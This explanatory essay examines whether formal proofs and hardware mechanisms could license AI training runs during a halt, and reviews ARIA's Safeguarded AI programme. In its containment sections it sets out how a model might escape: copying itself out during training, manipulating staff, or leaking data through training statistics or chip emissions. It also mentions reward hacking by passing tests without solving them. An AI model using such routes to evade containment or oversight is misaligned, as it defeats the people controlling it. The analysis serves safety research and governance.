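A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that no developer may go below until the monitoring milestone is reached.

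Perplexity tracks what a model has learned more directly than the computation caps of Aguirre and PauseAI do, but it has weaknesses as a legal threshold. InfoCom reports that Pachocki has conceded that values are hard to compare between companies and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ considerably in ability. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

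Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Society could loosen the limits as safeguards improve and people become more capable. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

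This has the form of a resumption condition, since it names an activity, a threshold and a type of evidence. The evidence is much weaker than a formal guarantee, because a developer could show that it reliably notices bad behaviour without bounding the resulting harm. Altman and Brockman argue that humans could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it far exceeded their understanding. Pachocki has not proposed a value for the first limit, and OpenAI leaves open how to enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

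## Can a proof license a training run, or only a deployment?

OpenAI's leaders are asking when developers may build more powerful systems, but researchers designed guaranteed-safe AI to determine whether a finished system may go into use. A licence could cover one deployment, one training run or scaling in general, and a developer would have to prove something different for each.

If an electricity company wanted an AI to balance its grid, a deployment licence would let it connect one particular controller to that grid. A training licence would let the developer of the underlying model run a specified training program in a specified data centre for, say, three months. A scaling licence would let every developer who follows certain rules keep training larger models, including ones nobody has designed yet.

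### Why the framework fits deployment

When the company applies for its deployment licence, the controller already exists, and its parameters are fixed, so a verifier can examine them. Dalrymple and colleagues say their approach does not depend on how developers produced the core AI system or how they contain it. If the AI proposes tomorrow's schedule for the power stations, the verifier can check the schedule without examining the AI.

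This is a strength for deployment decisions, because a schedule from a rival's model, or from a model trained on poisoned data, is as good as any other if it passes the check. But it also means that the guarantee is no evidence about whether making the system was safe. A model could copy itself out of the data centre during training and still produce a grid controller that passes certification.

ARIA's original plan has the same structure. Dalrymple's diagram of the gatekeeper workflow puts the pretraining process in brackets at the top, as something that has already happened, and ends with deployment of the proven system. Stakeholders in the plan make go/no-go decisions about new deployments, releases and publications, but not about training runs.

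For the work in between, Dalrymple relied on ordinary security. The developer would work in a secure environment, with strict confidentiality agreements and rules about devices, to keep the model's parameters and main algorithmic ideas from leaking. He wanted this because success would make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse. Until a certificate passed, however, the secure environment would be the only protection against a possibly superhuman controller with no guarantee.

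Other safety rules also apply mostly to deployment, including safety cases as Feakins and colleagues define them. The risk processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover models the company has deployed externally and some internal deployments where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI's later guidelines for reinforcement learning are an exception.

Scaling in general is the hardest case because there is no fixed list of systems to prove anything about. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a manifesto for AI that provably meets human requirements, describes "provable meta-contracts", which are formal constraints on how people may create or change other machine-enforced rules. A regulator might instead use one of these to prove that no training run can start without a valid certificate. That would show that the licensing procedure works as written,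 but each run would still need its own evidence of safety.

Dalrymple's theory of change, set out in ARIA's 2024 thesis, was more indirect. People would use advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and would use some of those systems to defend society against rogue AIs. Once the defences had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which he hoped would take less than 15 years, it would be safe to "unleash the full potential of superhuman AI agents". Nobody would have proved those agents safe, so releasing them would depend on the claim that the world could withstand unsafe ones. That claim is far larger than a bound on one grid controller, because the world model would have to include attackers of unknown ability, and it is hard to see how a certificate could settle it.

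### What a proof about a training run would have to establish

Training is not sealed off from the world. AI agents in training or evaluation reached outside systems in 2026, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported one such case, involving an unreleased model. If training were sealed off, it would need no proof, because a model could not hurt anyone until people used it.

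A developer who wanted to prove a training run safe would first have to choose a specification. ARIA's sample specification compares the harm under an AI controller with the harm if the controller does nothing. For a training run, doing nothing means not training the model. The comparison would then count any harm that anyone, including a thief, later did with the model. Because the definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires the world model to cover all relevant future effects, the developer would have to model the effects of a system over its whole lifetime before the system exists.

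Containment is a much narrower specification. It requires that, during the run, the facility has no effects on the outside world except approved ones, such as drawing power, giving off heat and sending training statistics to staff. It could be written like this:

for every θ in Θ and every h in H:  P( an unapproved effect crosses the boundary before time T ) < p

Here θ is one possible history of the network's parameters over the run, and Θ contains every history that a network of that size could have. h is one way the staff might behave, and H contains every way the developer is prepared to allow for. T is the end of the run and p is the highest acceptable probability. "For every" treats both what the model learns and what the staff do as nondeterministic.

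This specification is attractive because the developer doesn't have to know what the model will learn. The proof is about the containment, and it holds for anything that might be inside. Similarly, a proof that an operating system keeps programs out of each other's memory covers programs that nobody has written yet. Tegmark and Omohundro point to seL4, a small operating-system kernel with formally proved properties, though they say the proof took "gargantuan effort". They also note that it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That is certainly easier than specifying that an AI must not harm people.

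They also argue that leaving containment unproved is dangerous. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, then some sequence of events violates it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that sequence. This argument holds for the mathematical description of the computer. It is less useful in practice, because the shortest proof may be too long to find, and a real escape route may depend on something the description omits.

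The world model would have to describe at least the chips, the software, the network equipment, the power and cooling systems, and the staff. For its early applications, ARIA looked for domains that scientists already understand in principle and that are difficult mainly because they have many interacting parts. Much of a data centre fits this description, since engineers designed every chip and cable in it.

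However, the engineers' own description may be too abstract. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone hides an extra capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a backdoor. A world model that represents the chip as logic gates leaves out the capacitor, so a proof of containment would succeed even though the chip was compromised. The developer would need either a model closer to the physics or good evidence about how the manufacturer made the chips.

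People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a legible and accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, so the developer would have to treat human behaviour as nondeterministic. The proof would then have to cover everything a technician might do, and it would fail if a technician might plug in a cable that leads to the internet.

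The developer would have to change the building to make the theorem true. For example, the network equipment might accept a new connection only if two people approve it with separate keys. The proof could then assume that at most one of them misbehaves. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary employees but weaker for employees in contact with a very capable model, which might manipulate both keyholders. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that an AGI could probably manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail.

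The guarantee therefore still depends on the model's unknown capabilities, even though the formula covers every θ. A strong model might be able to talk an operator into breaking the rules and to signal through a chip's electromagnetic emissions, neither of which a weak model can do. To judge whether the world model has left out anything important, the developer needs some idea of how capable the model could become, and nobody knows that before the run. Dalrymple, who follows the field closely, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected by that date. He and his colleagues mention that a rigorous theory of how deep networks generalise might allow principled extrapolation from tests, but researchers are still working towards one.

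A model could also use approved effects to send information out. Suppose the only information allowed out is one 16-bit number an hour, such as a measure of the model's error, for 90 days. Those 2,160 numbers total 4,320 bytes, enough for more than a page of text. If the model can influence the numbers, it has a small channel to whoever reads them. At the end of the run, the developer will also want to take out the trained model. The containment proof does not cover anything after that, so it could license the run but not any use of the trained model.

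A regulator could license a training run in stages instead of requiring a proof of containment for the whole run in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a deployed system for a fixed period, and the same idea could apply to training. After each stage, the developer would measure the model's abilities, revise the world model to include any routes the model might now be able to use, and apply for the next stage. This still requires assuming a limit on how much the model's abilities can grow between measurements, and a sudden jump could exceed that limit. But the limit is easier to defend for the next week of training than for the next three months, so licensing in stages seems more workable.

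### Enforcing a licence in hardware

Even a good containment proof is useless if the developer can secretly run other code. Tegmark and Omohundro want to prevent this with provably compliant hardware, meaning physical devices proven to meet a formal specification, such as a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key. Another of their examples is a GPU, the type of chip on which developers train most large models, that runs only "proof-carrying code". This code comes with a formal proof that it meets the specification, and the GPU checks that proof before running the code. The chip would be physically unable to run anything else, so enforcement would not depend on developers fearing the courts.

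They suggest several uses that resemble the terms of a licence. An AI could have a built-in expiry date, which the hardware enforces with its own clock. Chips could contain a location sensor and work only in approved places. Chips could also need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep operating. The pair credit this idea to Aguirre, and it also fits his metered chips. A regulator would issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them across its hardware. If the tokens expired soon after issue, the regulator could shut down every AI that depended on them by stopping the supply.

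In 2023 this was a research agenda, and the pair listed most of its parts as open problems. They wanted proofs that a device would detect every physically possible attack on it. A chip can erase its cryptographic keys when it senses tampering, but an attacker could then knock out a whole data centre by setting off the sensors. Sensors can also be fooled. A hacker can alter a camera's video stream, for example, and location sensors have the same weakness.

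More recent proposals rely less on proof. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a system that would let developers make verifiable claims about their use of computing power without revealing proprietary information. Physical and cryptographic protections would guard against cheating, and people could update the rules as the technology changed. The options for modifying chips range from software changes to custom hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers trustworthy measurements of a workload's size and operating hours, limits on how many chips a developer may link into one training cluster, and checks on chips' locations. By April 2026 the field was large enough that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classified such mechanisms by feasibility, for regulators and treaty verification.

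Measuring the size of a run is fairly simple in principle. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and operates for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The run cannot have used more than

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ = 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The inspector doesn't need to know how efficiently the developer used the chips, because inefficiency only lowers the true figure. This run might exceed PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ but would be well below Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷. The bound covers only this cluster, so if the developer started from a model it had trained elsewhere, the inspector would have to add the earlier computation.

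A location check can use the speed of light. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a trusted server within one millisecond, it is no more than 150 kilometres away. This works only if the chip that answers is the one doing the training, which tamper protection helps ensure.

| Property of the run | What hardware could establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
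| Size | An upper limit on the computation, from the number of chips, their top speed and their hours | Earlier training of the same model elsewhere |
| Place | That the chips are within a certain distance of a trusted point | Whether someone has tampered with the chips |
| Duration | That the chips stop at a set time | Whether the developer continues the run on other chips |
| Authorisation | That the chips hold a valid, unexpired token | Whether the regulator was right to issue it |
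| Program and data | A cryptographic fingerprint of what the chips ran | What the model learned from it |
| Abilities and goals of the model | Nothing directly | Needs tests, or study of the model's internals |

The bottom two rows are the ones that matter for a training licence. In principle, the program, data and random numbers completely determine the trained model, but nobody can work out a large model's abilities from these inputs without training and examining it. Of two runs with the same size, location and authorisation, one could produce a harmless model of protein folding and the other a model that excels at cyberattacks.

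Tegmark and Omohundro would deal with this by deploying ordinary code instead of the neural network. They would let networks discover useful algorithms, have AI turn the algorithms into code, and then prove things about the code. They admit it is controversial to expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks. Even if they are right, a network has to learn the algorithm before anyone can extract it, so chips that run only proof-carrying code would need a weaker rule for training programs. That rule might require a proof that the program opens no network connections and ends by a certain date, which would again be containment, enforced by the chip.

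Hardware of this kind would still be very useful during a halt. A government could use it to check that a rival was observing the limits, and a regulator could use it to stop a licensed run midway. But the regulator would need other evidence to decide whether to grant the licence.

### Does the proof need the AI that a halt would forbid?

All of this assumes that someone can build the world models and find the proofs. The objection is that doing so may take an AI about as capable as the one the regulator is holding back, in which case no one could meet the condition during a halt.

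Tegmark and Omohundro raise a version of this objection against their own plan. One way to get verifiable code is for an AI to write down what it has learned. Humans are the only species that can do this fairly well, so the ability may not appear below the level of AGI. The safety method would then work only after developers had built the AGI it was supposed to make safe, which some researchers think would be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro's alternative is to have a second AI examine the trained network from outside. That might take less general ability, but in 2023 researchers still did most of this work by hand.

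World models raise the same difficulty. Some critics think the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, in part, that the most worrying AIs are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if an AI can do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reply has some force, but it shows only that an accurate model is possible once a dangerous AI exists. If nothing weaker can write the model down, a regulator who keeps the dangerous AI from being built won't have the model needed to prove it safe.

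In ARIA's 2024 workflow, the AIs that help write the world model and specification need not exceed roughly human level. This is plausible for its intended applications. Human experts already write models of power grids and epidemics, and AIs at their level could help them do it faster and in more detail. Any AI that is good enough at mathematics can search for a certificate, since the checker will catch its mistakes.

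A proof works less well as a condition for training than for deployment. No one can certify a controller before it has been trained, so a regulator that required a proof about the resulting model before allowing training would be setting a circular condition, and better AI assistants would not fix that. A proof that the facility can contain the model avoids this problem, because the facility exists before the run. But human-level modellers would still have to anticipate what a superhuman system might do. They might succeed for a grid controller, whose only outputs are instructions to power stations. It would be harder for a general-purpose model in a building full of computers and people, because it could act in many more ways that they would need to anticipate.

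If AI systems from 2026 are already good enough to help with the proofs, governments could freeze the frontier where it is and let researchers work with existing models. Some signs suggest that they are close. ARIA cancelled its plan to train specialised models partly because Dalrymple expected many of the capabilities his workflow needed "to come online soon by default". He assumed that companies would keep scaling, as they then did. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that AI could already write code at superhuman levels in narrow settings. She cited an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help, a job that would have taken engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

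This is good evidence about programming and probably about the formal side of the work, though measured results on finding proofs are a better guide to the latter. It is weaker evidence about world models, because engineers can check a rebuilt toolkit against the original, but nobody has a finished world model of a data centre to check a new one against. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which humans must audit carefully. A more capable AI could draft those faster, but it would also give the auditors more to read. Today's AI models are probably good enough to begin a serious attempt at a containment proof. If the attempt failed, the most likely reason would be a route out of the building that neither the models nor the auditors had identified.

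## What did the UK's Safeguarded AI programme try to show, and why did it change course?

In 2024, ARIA began funding the kinds of modelling and proof that a guarantee needs through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. It wanted to take AI systems from a world model to a checked certificate and then into everyday use, in jobs such as balancing a power grid. Success would have been good evidence that people can model a complicated part of the world well enough for a proof about it to be useful, but it would not have shown how to contain a training run. ARIA dropped the main demonstrations in 2025 and 2026 and turned to cybersecurity.

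### Three objections to answer

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to refute an objection. One area, Scaffolding, was meant to answer sceptics who might say that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. Dalrymple hoped to do this with software that would let specialists who are not mathematicians write models of their own fields.

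These models would have to fit together. For example, a lockdown changes how much electricity people use and when, so a model of an epidemic should feed into a model of the grid. Different fields use different mathematical languages, including differential equations for quantities that change smoothly and Markov processes for systems, like the pressure tank, that move at random from one state to another. Dalrymple wanted one language general enough to include them all, with a proof checker that AI systems could use to test their own work.

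Another objection was that AI systems proven to meet their specifications would cost too much to compete with ordinary AI. To answer this, researchers in the Machine Learning area would train a controller for a complex system and prove a limit on its probability of causing harm. They would then show in simulation that it performed better than uncertified controllers and coped better when things went wrong. ARIA set aside £18 million for this work, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, and intended to give it to a single non-profit organisation. It first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

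Even if the technology worked, businesses might buy mainstream AI instead. The Applications area would answer this objection by getting an organisation to keep a certified system in real use. ARIA (2024) planned to spend £5.4 million on ten teams in a first phase and £8.4 million on a second phase about a year later. Before the programme's own tools were ready, the first-phase teams would find out what customers needed, collect data and draft models by hand.

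Besides power grids, Dalrymple suggested supply chains, clinical trial design, and 5G phone networks, where an AI could decide how masts aim their signals and share out radio channels. He wanted AI to beat existing operations on performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. Full adoption in that domain should be worth billions of pounds.

He required the problems for these demonstrations to come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to larger than anyone can handle today, so that researchers could see how large a problem their methods could solve. Each problem also needed an existing method to compare against. Scientists had to understand the domain and be able to measure it, and small errors in the starting conditions could not make the predictions unreliable. These criteria were sensible for a first demonstration, but they excluded most of what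 makes world models hard to get right.

### The game behind the plan

Dalrymple also needed a reason for rival developers to hold back. Keeping superhuman AI inside certified systems until the world could withstand rogue AI would cost them money, and each would worry that a rival might race ahead. In an appendix to the 2024 thesis, he models the problem as a game in which two players each choose once between a "safe" design and a "mainstream" one. The safe choice amounts to a temporary restriction on scaling, so the game also roughly models whether developers would keep to a halt.

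He assumes the following:

- An accident leaves both players with nothing. Its probability is 0.6 per cent if the winner of the race used a safe design and 50 per cent if the winner used a mainstream one.
- Without an accident, winning the race with mainstream AI is worth 1, and losing to it is worth 0.1.
- If both players make the same choice, each wins half the time. A safe player beats a mainstream player only 5 per cent of the time.
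- The restriction lasts ten years. In that time, safe systems earn 16.9 per cent of what unrestricted AI would earn, and afterwards they earn the full amount.
- Players discount future returns by 5.33 per cent a year, the main US interest rate when he wrote the thesis.
- Someone who loses to a safe design still gets 99 per cent of what the winner gets, because its developers would share the benefits.

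The value of a successful safe design depends on how much of the future lies beyond the restriction. At this discount rate, returns after the tenth year make up 1.0533^(−10), or about 59.5 per cent, of the present value of all returns. The first ten years make up the other 40.5 per cent, of which a safe player gets only 16.9 per cent. The total is

0.595 + 0.405 × 0.169 ≈ 0.663

for the winner, and 99 per cent of that, or 0.657, for the loser. The four possible payoffs are then:

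- **Both choose safe:** 0.994 × (½ × 0.663 + ½ × 0.657) ≈ 0.66
- **Mainstream against a safe rival:** 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 ≈ 0.51
- **Safe against a mainstream rival:** 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08
- **Both choose mainstream:** 0.5 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1) ≈ 0.28

| Your payoff | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| You choose safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
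| You choose mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

You do best by matching your rival's choice. If your rival chooses safe, choosing safe gives you 0.66 rather than 0.51, and if your rival chooses mainstream, choosing mainstream gives you 0.28 rather than 0.08. Both matching outcomes are stable, because neither player can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone, so that one who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare catches nothing.

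Both players prefer the safe outcome, but that doesn't mean they will reach it. Suppose you think your rival will choose safe with probability p. Choosing safe is better for you only if

0.66p + 0.08(1 − p) > 0.51p + 0.28(1 − p),

which requires p to be more than about 57 per cent. A player who had no idea what the other would do, and treated it as a coin toss, would choose mainstream. This is one reason why Dalrymple cared about certificates that rivals could check. He mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. He also wanted the Scaffolding software to be open source, so that patents would not get in the way of an international system for checking certificates.

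### Which inputs carry the result

The stable safe outcome depends heavily on the 50 per cent accident risk. Call this risk r and leave everything else unchanged. A player who defects on a safe rival gets 0.95(1 − r) from winning the race, plus about 0.03 from the few cases in which the rival wins. Defecting pays if

0.95(1 − r) + 0.033 > 0.656,

or, in other words, if r is below about 34 per cent. A developer who put the risk at 10 per cent would expect 0.89 from defecting and only 0.66 from cooperating. If both developers reasoned this way, each would end up with about 0.50. The game would have become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off with restraint but neither has a reason to choose it.

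Dalrymple chose 50 per cent because, with two possible outcomes, any other figure could be further from the true probability, not because he had estimated it from evidence about AI. His method is a reasonable way to express complete ignorance, but developers do not consider themselves completely ignorant. The game depends on what the players believe, and a chief executive who trusts the company's safety team may well believe the probability is far below 34 per cent.

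He gives no derivation for the 0.6 per cent risk of a safe design either. The adequacy of the world model affects the game through this figure, which has to include the chance that the model leaves out a route to harm. With the other inputs unchanged, though, the safe outcome remains stable until the accident risk of a safe design reaches about 24 per cent. So two rivals could keep cooperating even with poor world models if they thought the alternative carried about even odds of disaster. No regulator would accept a risk anywhere near 24 per cent, so stability in the game is a much weaker test than a licence would be.

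The economic returns from safe systems matter even less. If they were zero for ten years, mutual restraint would still be worth 0.59, against 0.50 for defection. The length of the restriction matters more. With returns at 16.9 per cent, it could last about 17 years before defection became worth more than restraint. The discount rate has a similar effect, and the interest rate on safe short-term loans is probably too low a rate for a company that fears being overtaken. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a ten-year restriction would be worth 0.48, slightly less than the 0.50 for defection.

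A revised version of the thesis describes the expectations Dalrymple hoped the programme would change. He thought that people in 2024 expected the safe path to take 30 years and to earn 3 per cent of normal returns meanwhile. On those figures, both players would rather race than hold back together, since mutual restraint is worth only 0.23. A successful programme would lead them to expect 13 years and 6 per cent, which makes restraint stable by a small margin, 0.53 against 0.50. The demonstrations therefore had a political purpose as well as a technical one, because a working grid controller would be evidence that the safe path was shorter and more profitable than people thought.

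The real contest also has more than two players. If five developers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59 per cent. A developer that held back in the first year could still defect in the sixth, after the others had given up five years of progress. Dalrymple calls his framework the simplest possible one, and it is mainly useful for showing which beliefs would have to change before a voluntary restriction could last.

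### From the gatekeeper to cybersecurity

The programme dropped its Machine Learning area first. In November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA that shortly before applications for the main phase closed, he had mentioned to colleagues that he would probably not select any team. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and its chief executive agreed. By then, Dalrymple expected general frontier models to gain many of the needed capabilities anyway, and their progress, as measured by METR, had exceeded his expectations.

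This reasoning is stronger for some of the area's work than for the rest. AI companies have commercial reasons to improve at mathematics and programming, and better general models should help with writing world models, finding proofs and training controllers. But companies have little reason to train certified grid controllers and compare them with uncertified ones. Faster progress reduced the need for the team to develop new capabilities, but it did not answer the objection about cost.

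In 2026, ARIA also cancelled the second phase of physical applications, for which it had planned the £8.4 million. It had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan assumed that companies might keep AI with dangerous uses off the open market, which ARIA concluded had turned out to be false. A certified controller could still run a grid more safely, but it would not stop someone from attacking the grid with a freely available model. The first-phase projects continued to their planned end, and ARIA said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress.

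Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, took over as director. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher. A decade earlier, at the US defence research agency DARPA, she had led a programme that showed formally verified software could withstand determined hackers. Dalrymple had already cited her work as a reason to turn to cybersecurity. He also argued that researchers get results faster in information technology than in physical industries, which matters if AI may soon transform society.

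The new thesis of May 2026 confirmed the change. Ammann moved the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann said the direction had changed because AI had advanced faster than the original plan expected and international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely to come in time. ARIA would instead try to make society more resilient. The programme now has two areas, Tooling and Applications, and is due to end in late 2027.

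The most important change for guaranteed-safe AI is what the programme aims to verify. In November 2025, ARIA still described its aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". By June 2026, it wanted fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems. The original certificate would have covered an AI system and its effects on the world, whereas the new ones will mostly cover software that AI helps to write, such as a firewall protecting the connections between a power station and its control room. Such a firewall would be valuable, but a proof that it works is no evidence that the AI that wrote it is safe to deploy, let alone to scale up.

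Ammann still hopes to move on to physical systems such as energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. She also wants better scientific models of subjects such as epidemics, the climate and the economy. Where the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain, she suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. This is a sensible aim for science, but it would not be enough for a safety guarantee, because two models of an epidemic can each be free of contradictions and still predict very different numbers of deaths.

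### Would the same reasons apply during a halt?

The change of course does not prove that the world is too complex to model. ARIA reported no failed attempt to build a world model of a grid, and Dalrymple made his decision about the Machine Learning area before the main-phase applications were in, so it was not based on finished work.

The change also gives no reason for optimism about world models. ARIA had planned to compare a certified controller with existing methods, first in simulation and then in practice, but it cancelled the funding for both steps. Without the results of that comparison, it is no clearer than it was in 2024 whether a model audited by human experts would match a working system closely enough for its proof to hold, or what the audit would cost.

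Dalrymple has become much more pessimistic since his 2024 thesis. In January 2026 he told The Guardian that people cannot assume advanced AI systems are reliable, and that the science needed to make them reliable was "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure", as quoted in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*. He thought the next best option was to control and limit the damage.

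But his pessimism and both of ARIA's reasons for changing course assume that companies keep scaling at full speed. During a halt, researchers would have more time, and there would be less pressure to deploy systems before anyone understood them. If several countries had agreed to the halt, international cooperation would also look more realistic than it did to Ammann in May 2026. A government that stopped frontier training would therefore have good reason to revive the cancelled demonstrations, and could do so with much stronger AI assistance than was available in 2024.

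The assumption that dangerous models stay off the market would be harder to restore, because a halt on training doesn't recall models that people have already downloaded. Attackers would still have access to capable AI, and certified systems would have to operate despite that, so ARIA's shift towards defence would make sense even after a halt.

The new programme is in some tension with a halt, however. Dalrymple wants frontier companies to use ARIA's open-source tools as training tasks for their next models, which a halt would stop them from training. A model that writes ordinary code can sometimes earn its reward by passing the tests without solving the problem, but cheating is much harder if it has to prove that the code works in every case. Training on these tasks could make future models better at verification, which would make the tools more useful. A regulator might still allow narrow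 training for proof search during a halt.

### What the funded projects have produced

Most of the programme's visible work so far is theoretical. ARIA funded 22 projects to develop the mathematics of world models, specifications and certificates, and wants them to lead to a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. One project, led by Fernando Rosas of the University of Sussex, studies world models that describe a system at several levels of detail. Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham works on supermartingale certificates, such as the pressure tank's, for specifications about how events unfold over time. By September 2026, at least seven of the theory projects had closed and at least eleven were still active, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

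Six other teams study how the technology should fit into society. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick is looking for fair ways to combine different people's safety preferences, which a specification needs to reflect more than its authors' views. A team from Birmingham and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany is working on safety verification that preserves privacy, which could help the rivals in Dalrymple's game check each other's systems without revealing their own secrets.

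ARIA has highlighted an application project on the supply of medicines, run by a team called SAILS under the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses for certified AI. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. This is the most relevant result so far for world models, because it shows that specialists can help to describe a messy industry formally. But ARIA reports no certificate, no bound on the probability of harm and no comparison with how companies manage their supplies today. Those were due in later stages, so their absence is little evidence of how good the models are.

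The programme's next substantial evidence should come from cybersecurity. ARIA's first cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026. It offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each "Blue Team" that would build verified software, and £2 million to £3 million to a "Red Team" that would attack it, according to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants. Innovate UK Business Connect says ARIA has since opened a rolling call for more Blue Teams, with awards of the same size and a first cut-off at the end of October.

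The Blue Teams must produce software good enough for everyday use and supply machine-checked proofs of its most important security properties. They must also state their assumptions and what they think an attacker can do. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a central partner will try to break each system they verify.

These attacks could partly replace the test of world models that ARIA cancelled. If the proof is valid and the attackers still get in, either the model of the machine or of the attacker left something out, or the specification permitted the harm. A record of how often this happened and what the teams had missed would give regulators some of the first systematic data on how proofs fail in practice. Software is an easier case than a hospital or a power grid, because engineers designed the whole system and can repeat an attack as often as they like. If verified software often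 failed under these conditions, regulators would have little reason to trust a proof about anything more complicated. In early December 2026, about a year before the programme's planned end, ARIA had not yet announced which teams had won funding in the first call.

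## How far have safety specifications and verifiers come?

ARIA turned to verified software just as AI was making machine-checked proofs much easier to produce. Until recently, experts had to write these proofs by hand, which took so much work that formal verification was rare. Specifications have improved more slowly, which limits the value of the proofs, because a proof shows only that software meets its specification.

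### Proofs by hand

The best-known piece of verified software is seL4, the small operating-system kernel that Tegmark and Omohundro cite. A kernel is the core program that controls what every other program on a computer may do. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what an abstract specification requires. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of code. It assumes that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code work correctly.

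DARPA's HACMS programme, which Kathleen Fisher started, tested whether this kind of work could stop real attackers. Engineers rebuilt critical software for a small quadcopter and for the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that a red team had six weeks and the full source code, and that the engineers gave it control of one part of the helicopter's computer. The team could not break out of that part or disrupt the flight.

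The engineers had verified only selected components of the helicopter, and the failure of one attack doesn't show that the next will fail. HACMS is still the best evidence that a proof about software can hold up in practice against people trying to break it.

### Proofs by AI

Mathematics was the first field in which AI systems showed they could write formal proofs. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. According to Nature Asia (2025), the researchers automatically translated mathematical statements into Lean to create 80 million practice problems. AlphaProof then learned to prove them by reinforcement learning. Because Lean rejects any invalid step, AlphaProof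 could not earn a reward with an argument that only looked convincing.

AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, according to Google DeepMind's *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (2024). This result was equivalent to a silver medal.

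Two years later, AI systems were working on unsolved problems. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with Lean proofs containing no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time.

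OpenAI has supplied Lean versions of many of these proofs, and it warns that some of the others could contain errors. The 722 manuscripts are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of Lean proofs would be, though the formalised ones alone would have been hard to imagine when Dalrymple wrote ARIA's first thesis. They make it unlikely that an AI will fail to find a certificate for lack of mathematical ability. But mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem states before anyone proves it, and there is no such agreement on what it means for a grid controller to be safe.

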